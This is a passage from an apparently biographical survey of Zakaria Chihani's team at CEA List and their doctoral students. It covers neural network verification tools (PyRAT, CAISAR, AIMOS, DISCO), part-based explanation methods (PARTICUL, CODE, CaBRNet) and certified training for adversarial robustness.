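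The problem has a known solution for at least one kind of verifier. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou, a verifier that treats the network as a set of linear equations and splits on its ReLUs. Their toy network has inputs x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the question is whether its output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. In one branch of the search, both ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass their input through unchanged. The number b₂ that enters the second ReLU is then

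$$b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2 \;\le\; -2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 = -2$$

But an active ReLU needs an input of at least 0, so this branch is impossible. The certificate for the branch is a short list of multipliers that produce this equation from the original ones. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare, and it does this for every branch.

On ACAS-Xu, producing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the problem. The method handles ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which PyRAT supports.

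There is some evidence that PyRAT's "safe" verdicts are reliable. It was one of two tools that passed as correct on a benchmark of networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden from verifiers. But this is still testing, and the competition doesn't prove the verdicts correct either. When two tools disagree there, the organisers accept "safe" unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample, so an error that no rival can refute goes unnoticed. The omission is surprising for a group led by somebody who wrote his thesis on checkable proofs.

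### CAISAR and AIMOS

Verifiers have different strengths and often different ways of stating requirements. CAISAR lets a user write the specification once, in a language based on WhyML, and send it to several verifiers. It then gathers the results in a common form. The 2023 slides list the verifiers PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, nnenum and Marabou for neural networks, SAVer for support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and Colibri for XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. Chihani compared the strategy to that of Frama-C and Why3 for conventional software.

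The platform is open source. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* reports that it has been applied to ACAS-Xu, handwritten digits and weld inspection at Renault, and that it has users at the universities of Dortmund and Edinburgh. Getting separate provers to work together on a system with several kinds of model was still a future goal.

AIMOS relies on metamorphic testing, not proof. It checks whether a known change to an input produces the expected change, or no change, in the output. A slightly darkened photograph of a weld should get the same verdict as the original. If an approaching aircraft's position is mirrored from left to right, advice to turn one way should become advice to turn the other way. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for either input, only how the two answers should relate, so AIMOS can generate tests automatically from existing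 data.

AIMOS doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on images, tables and time series, but it finds failures only among the inputs it tries. Lemesle, Varasse, Chihani and Dominique Tachet presented an industrial application in 2023, according to dblp. By the end of that year, Chihani considered AIMOS mature and saw few opportunities for exploratory research in it.

### Research projects and industrial use

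Much of this work took place within Confiance.ai, a multi-partner programme on trustworthy AI that the research institute SystemX led until 2024. Under the programme, CEA List developed CAISAR and adapted PyRAT to larger images by reducing its memory use and moving work to graphics processors. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports that AIMOS was also developed there. Chihani's own contribution is harder to separate from his team's. SystemX launched a successor project in June 2026, but IRT SystemX (2026) does not list CEA among the project's initial partners.

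SAIF, the national project for which Chihani prepared his 2023 slides, is closer to basic research. He listed eight tasks for his group, including an open verification framework built on CAISAR, the analysis of newer network designs such as transformers, and training methods that make networks easier to verify. Others involved monitoring a system in use and combining verification with explanation.

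In April 2024 he gave a ten-minute industry talk at CAIN, a conference on AI engineering. In the abstract, *Trustworthy AI* (Chihani, 2024), he argued that researchers must turn methods that are feasible in theory into usable tools that can cope with real problems, and must do so while the field moves quickly. He called fundamental research a bedrock but chose to talk about collaborations with companies. The mooring lines and the Airbus system support his case, since in both a company had a definite requirement and a network small enough to analyse.

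His colleagues have since described the tools' remaining limits. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks*, an article also published in its *2025 Scientific Report*, presents research by Girard-Satabin, Lemesle and others, not including Chihani. They found that the usual benchmarks favour a narrow class of problems, far from what industrial users need. They also found that verifiers accept only very low-level descriptions of a requirement, so specification languages can express much that no verifier can check. CAISAR cannot remove this limit alone because it depends on those verifiers.

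For example, a bank might require that a higher income never lower an applicant's credit score, all else being equal. This requirement compares two runs of the same network, which VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's standard specification format, could not express. Ladner and colleagues, who include Girard-Satabin, report that version 2.0 came out in 2026 and can describe several networks and non-linear conditions. Most tools handled most of the new specifications that year and went back to the old format for anything they didn't recognise.

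## Doctoral students and their research, 2019 to 2025

Julien Girard-Satabin's thesis addressed two of the difficulties with verifying neural networks: writing a requirement for images and coping with the number of cases. Chihani co-supervised it and, later, Serge Durand's thesis on training and verification. He also worked closely with a third doctoral student, Romain Xu-Darme, on explaining what image classifiers do, but Chihani's formal role there is uncertain.

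### Julien Girard-Satabin: simulators and linear regions

Marc Schoenauer directed the thesis, and his Inria colleague Guillaume Charpiat was the other co-supervisor. LRI, the Paris-Saclay computer science laboratory where Girard-Satabin was registered, lists February 2020 as the starting date, although his CAMUS preprint had appeared by then. He defended on 9 November 2021.

He found three reasons why the methods that work on ordinary software fail on neural networks: nobody can formally specify inputs such as photographs, ReLUs create too many cases, and verification tools had no common way to represent a network.

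CAMUS, short for Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators, deals with the first cause. Carmakers increasingly train and test driving software on simulated images. A simulator starts from parameters, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather, and draws an image from them. A pedestrian is very hard to define in pixels, but in the parameters it is just an entry with a position. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, therefore proposed stating the requirement over the parameters:

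$$\forall s \in S,\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s))\big)$$

Here s is a list of parameters, g is the simulator, f is the network and Φ is the requirement. For example, Φ might require the output "brake" whenever s places a pedestrian in front of the car.

They also suggested splitting the network in two. One part, p, recovers the parameters from the image, and the other decides what to do. The requirement for p is that its answer be close to the truth:

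$$\forall s \in S,\quad \|s - p(g(s))\| \le \varepsilon$$

Engineers could then prove p correct once and reverify only the decision part when traffic rules change. But they could no longer train perception and control together, even though joint training often works better.

The main obstacle is translating the simulator into logic, which is necessary because the verifier has to reason about the simulator as well as the network. The authors left this for later. In their toy example, the images are black and white, the obstacles are single pixels, and the network has to signal a change of direction if there is an obstacle in the lower half of the image. The simulator then reduces to the condition that every pixel is 0 or 1, so the example avoids the difficult translation. In the abstract they announced a successful proof, but they held the experimental results back for a later version. Even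 a full proof would cover only pedestrians that the simulator can draw.

*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) deals with the second cause by dividing the inputs into regions where each ReLU stays either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Within a region the network is a linear function, which is easy to verify, so the method verifies each region separately.

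For example, a network might take one input x between −1 and 2 and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which must stay between 0 and 1. The two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but only three can occur.

1. The first ReLU is off for x < 0 and on for x ≥ 0. Both are possible, so the algorithm splits the problem.
2. If x < 0, the second ReLU must be off too, because it needs x ≥ 1 to be on. The output is 0.
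3. If x ≥ 0, the second ReLU can be off or on, so the algorithm splits again. For x between 0 and 1 the output is x, and from 1 upwards it is x − (x − 1) = 1.

The requirement holds in all three regions. Plain intervals would have given an output between −1 and 2 and no verdict.

A network with n ReLUs could have up to 2ⁿ regions. Most of the trained networks had far fewer, about 10 to 100 times fewer than a much tighter theoretical bound allows, but the number still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The table gives the running times in seconds for four of the tasks.

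| Task | Without splitting | Finding the regions | Verifying the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in 5 × 5 images | 132 | 0.86 | 23.7 |
| Obstacles in 7 × 7 images | over 10,000 | 15.4 | 1,393 |
| Product of 4 numbers, largest network | 5.43 | 13.1 | 0.71 |
| Product of 7 numbers | 0.05 | 227 | 16.8 |

DISCO clearly won on the images. It lost on every multiplication task when the search for regions is included, although the list of regions can be reused for other requirements on the same network. The two wins are less impressive than they look, because the competing method on images was Z3, a general-purpose solver, while on multiplication it was Gurobi, a specialised optimiser. The network for 7 × 7 images also has only about 36 hidden neurons.

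The multiplication tasks also show how a solver limits which properties can be checked. Gurobi needed linear conditions, and a product is not linear. For two numbers x and y between 0.5 and 2, the authors therefore checked only that the output was at least x + y − 1.5, a condition that the correct product meets but many wrong answers also meet.

They tried a training method that pushes the borders between regions away from the training examples. In some cases it cut the number of regions by a factor of ten to a hundred, but it made the networks less accurate. In some networks, a few regions contained almost 70 per cent of 10,000 random inputs, so verifying those regions first would give a partial guarantee with fairly little computation.

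To deal with the third cause, Girard-Satabin built ISAIEH, a prototype that translates networks into a form solvers can read. He stayed at CEA List after his defence and worked on CAISAR, which has a similar aim.

### Romain Xu-Darme: parts and explanations

Xu-Darme defended his thesis in Grenoble on 29 November 2023. Georges Quénot and Marie-Christine Rousset, of the computer science laboratory there, wrote two of the thesis's main papers with him and Chihani. All three may have supervised him, but the announcement of the defence does not name a director or supervisors. In the abstract of his thesis, *Algorithms and evaluation metrics for improving trust in machine learning* (Xu-Darme, 2023), he argued that people can trust an image classifier only if it performs well, can estimate its own uncertainty and can be explained.

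His algorithm PARTICUL finds the parts that objects of one kind share, such as the heads and legs of birds, without anyone marking them first. An existing image network turns each picture into a 14 × 14 grid, with a list of numbers in every cell. A detector is a list of the same length. PARTICUL compares it with all 196 cells and gives each cell a score, which is higher for better matches. The scores add up to 1.

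Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022), in *PARTICUL*, trained the detectors with two aims. Each detector should put most of its share into one 3 × 3 block of cells, and no cell should receive more than 1 from all the detectors together. If two detectors each put 0.9 on the same cell, its total is 1.8, and training penalises the excess of 0.8. Without this penalty, every detector trained on birds ended up detecting the head.

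People name the detectors afterwards by what they pick out. Each detector has a confidence measure, which compares its best match in a new picture with its best matches in the training pictures. A leg detector usually gave lower scores when the legs were hidden. It also found legs in some pictures where human annotators had marked the legs as not visible.

The authors then built a classifier that uses only the parts. With ten parts, it identified the correct species, out of 200, in 82.3 per cent of bird pictures, compared with 83.3 per cent for the same kind of network using the whole image. For 196 car models, the figures were 88.6 and 89.3 per cent. Losing a point or less is a good result, but the gain in transparency is limited. A user can see which part counted towards which species, but not why, because each part has its own classifier with two layers of 4,096 neurons.

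A classifier will also give an answer for a picture unlike anything it was trained on. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) presents CODE, a method that adapts PARTICUL to recognise such pictures. Two of the authors worked for Thales UK. CODE has four or six detectors for each class. If the classifier's answer is "bird" but the detectors find no wings, beak or tail, the object is probably something else, and CODE can show the user which parts are missing.

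CODE came eighth of 14 methods at telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones that were fairly similar to the training data. On average, it scored a familiar picture higher than an unfamiliar one 80.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best method and 81.9 per cent for the simplest, which uses the classifier's highest probability as its confidence. CODE came first on a test that the authors designed. They blurred, darkened, rotated or added noise to pictures by increasing amounts and measured how steadily each method's confidence fell. CODE averaged 0.75 out of a possible 1, and the next best method averaged 0.69. The case for CODE therefore rests mostly on its explanations, which the authors had not yet tested on users.

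The explanations that image classifiers give for their decisions can also be wrong. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two classifiers from other research groups, justify a decision by showing a patch of the new picture beside a similar patch from a training picture. When the pictures are of birds, both patches sometimes show only branches, as if the classifier had ignored the bird. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues investigated whether the fault lay in the classifiers or in how they display the patches. Both classifiers compare cells of a grid, much as PARTICUL does. To display a cell, they enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, even though the cell's contents may depend on pixels anywhere in the picture.

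The authors compared the default display with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. They first deleted the pixels that each method marked as most important, up to 2 per cent of the picture, which should lower the similarity if those pixels matter. For ProtoTree's training patches of birds, the similarity stayed at 98 per cent of its original value on average with the default display, and fell to about 77 per cent with PRP, the better of the two tracing methods.

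They then used the bird outlines that came with the dataset to check the patches. The share of ProtoTree's training patches that were almost entirely background was 35.4 per cent according to the default display, but only 0.5 per cent, a single patch, according to PRP. The test was lenient, since a patch passed if just 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. ProtoTree had apparently been using the birds, and the default display was misleading. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet, whose pictures were already cropped around the bird.

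The authors expected four other classifiers that share ProtoPNet's display code to have the same problem, but did not test them. They also doubted that such classifiers are explainable by design, because a user who sees two correctly placed patches may still not know what makes them similar.

The tests led to CaBRNet, a software library that Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024) presented in *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*. It runs ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in one framework, accepts models trained with their original code and includes extended versions of some of the tests. One of its five display methods gives random results as a baseline for the others. Support for four more classifiers was planned.

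Xu-Darme was working at CEA List by then. The institute has since combined PARTICUL with PyRAT to detect attacks on image classifiers, according to its *Countering threats to artificial intelligence systems*. PyRAT covers changes too small to see, while PARTICUL is meant for attacks that disturb its part detectors. CEA List gives no detection rates there.

### Serge Durand: splitting inputs and training for robustness

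François Terrier of CEA List directed Durand's thesis. Chihani co-supervised it with Caterina Urban of Inria, who had been on Girard-Satabin's jury. Durand's home page lists two internships before the doctorate, one at Inria on verifying ACAS-Xu and one at LSL on PyRAT. He began the doctorate in November 2021 and defended his thesis on 19 December 2025. It is unclear what he did next.

In *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, Durand (2025) looked for better ways to tighten the bounds that verifiers compute and for other uses of those bounds.

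His first contribution, published in 2022, was ReCIPH, a rule for choosing which input PyRAT should split. A bad choice doubles the work and gains little. In one of his toy examples, a single split narrowed the computed output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20], which would be enough to prove that the output never exceeds 21.

ReCIPH chooses which input to split by using the coefficients in PyRAT's formulas, which show how strongly the output depends on each input, instead of simply choosing the input with the widest range. Suppose the output is roughly 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 10. Although x₂ has the wider range, it can change the output by only 1, while x₁ can change it by 3, so x₁ is the better input to split. Durand credits the rule with part of PyRAT's success at VNN-COMP 2024, though the competition did not measure its effect separately. The rule is designed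 for networks with few inputs, so it doesn't solve PyRAT's difficulties with images.

His second question was whether training a network for provable robustness also protects it against actual attacks. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training picture and the network learns from the altered version. Strong attacks take five or ten steps, which slows training. One-step attacks are faster but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist that attack while its accuracy against stronger ones suddenly drops to almost zero.

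Certified training computes interval bounds, as PyRAT's simplest method does, and trains the network on the worst case that they permit. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which measures error, and the true worst-case loss lies between the two estimates:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; L_{\text{interval}}$$

The attack may miss the worst picture, and the intervals include outputs that no picture can produce. Researchers generally thought that certified training made networks easier to verify but weaker against real attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested this view, mainly with an existing method that combines the two estimates:

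$$L = L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{interval}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Multiplying the attack and interval losses matters in deep networks, where the interval loss can be very large. With an attack loss of 0.5, an interval loss of 5,000 and α = 0.1, the result is about 1.3. A weighted average would be about 500, nearly all of it from the interval loss.

The table shows the percentage of test pictures that a seven-layer network still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The fractions are the largest change allowed to a pixel value, as a share of its full range.

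| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Five-step attack | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten-step attack | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| One-step attack and intervals | 38.4 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Intervals only | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |

Adding intervals prevented the collapse of one-step training. On CIFAR-10, the combination did better than training with the five-step attack at every size of change. Training with intervals alone did best at the two larger sizes, although its lead over training with the ten-step attack at 16/255 is within the margin of error. For the network trained with intervals alone at 24/255, interval bounds proved robustness for 16.6 per cent of the pictures, nearly all of those that survived AutoAttack.

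These scores are still low. A network that gave the same answer to every picture would get 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, and no attack could change its answer. On CIFAR-100 the multi-step attacks remained clearly better.

The results also depend on the network and the training schedule. With a deeper network and a short schedule, interval methods still beat the five-step attack at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 and trained faster, but they did much worse at 12/255. The authors had tuned them for the largest change and thought separate tuning would reduce this gap. Tuning for resistance to attack also noticeably lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

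To save time, De Palma and colleagues designed ForwAbs, a penalty that needs one extra pass through the network, while intervals need about two. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and measures how far a small change in the input could spread. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting. In the tests in the table, it scored 14.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, close to the combined method, and 17.6 per cent at 16/255, slightly below the five-step attack.

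The last part of Durand's thesis concerns formal explanations. A formal explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the network's decision even if all the other features vary within a stated bound. If a network is robust to changes in every pixel at once, the explanation is empty, because the decision holds without fixing any of them. Durand therefore trained networks to resist changes only in selected groups of features. He presents this as a first step towards short explanations with a smaller loss of accuracy.
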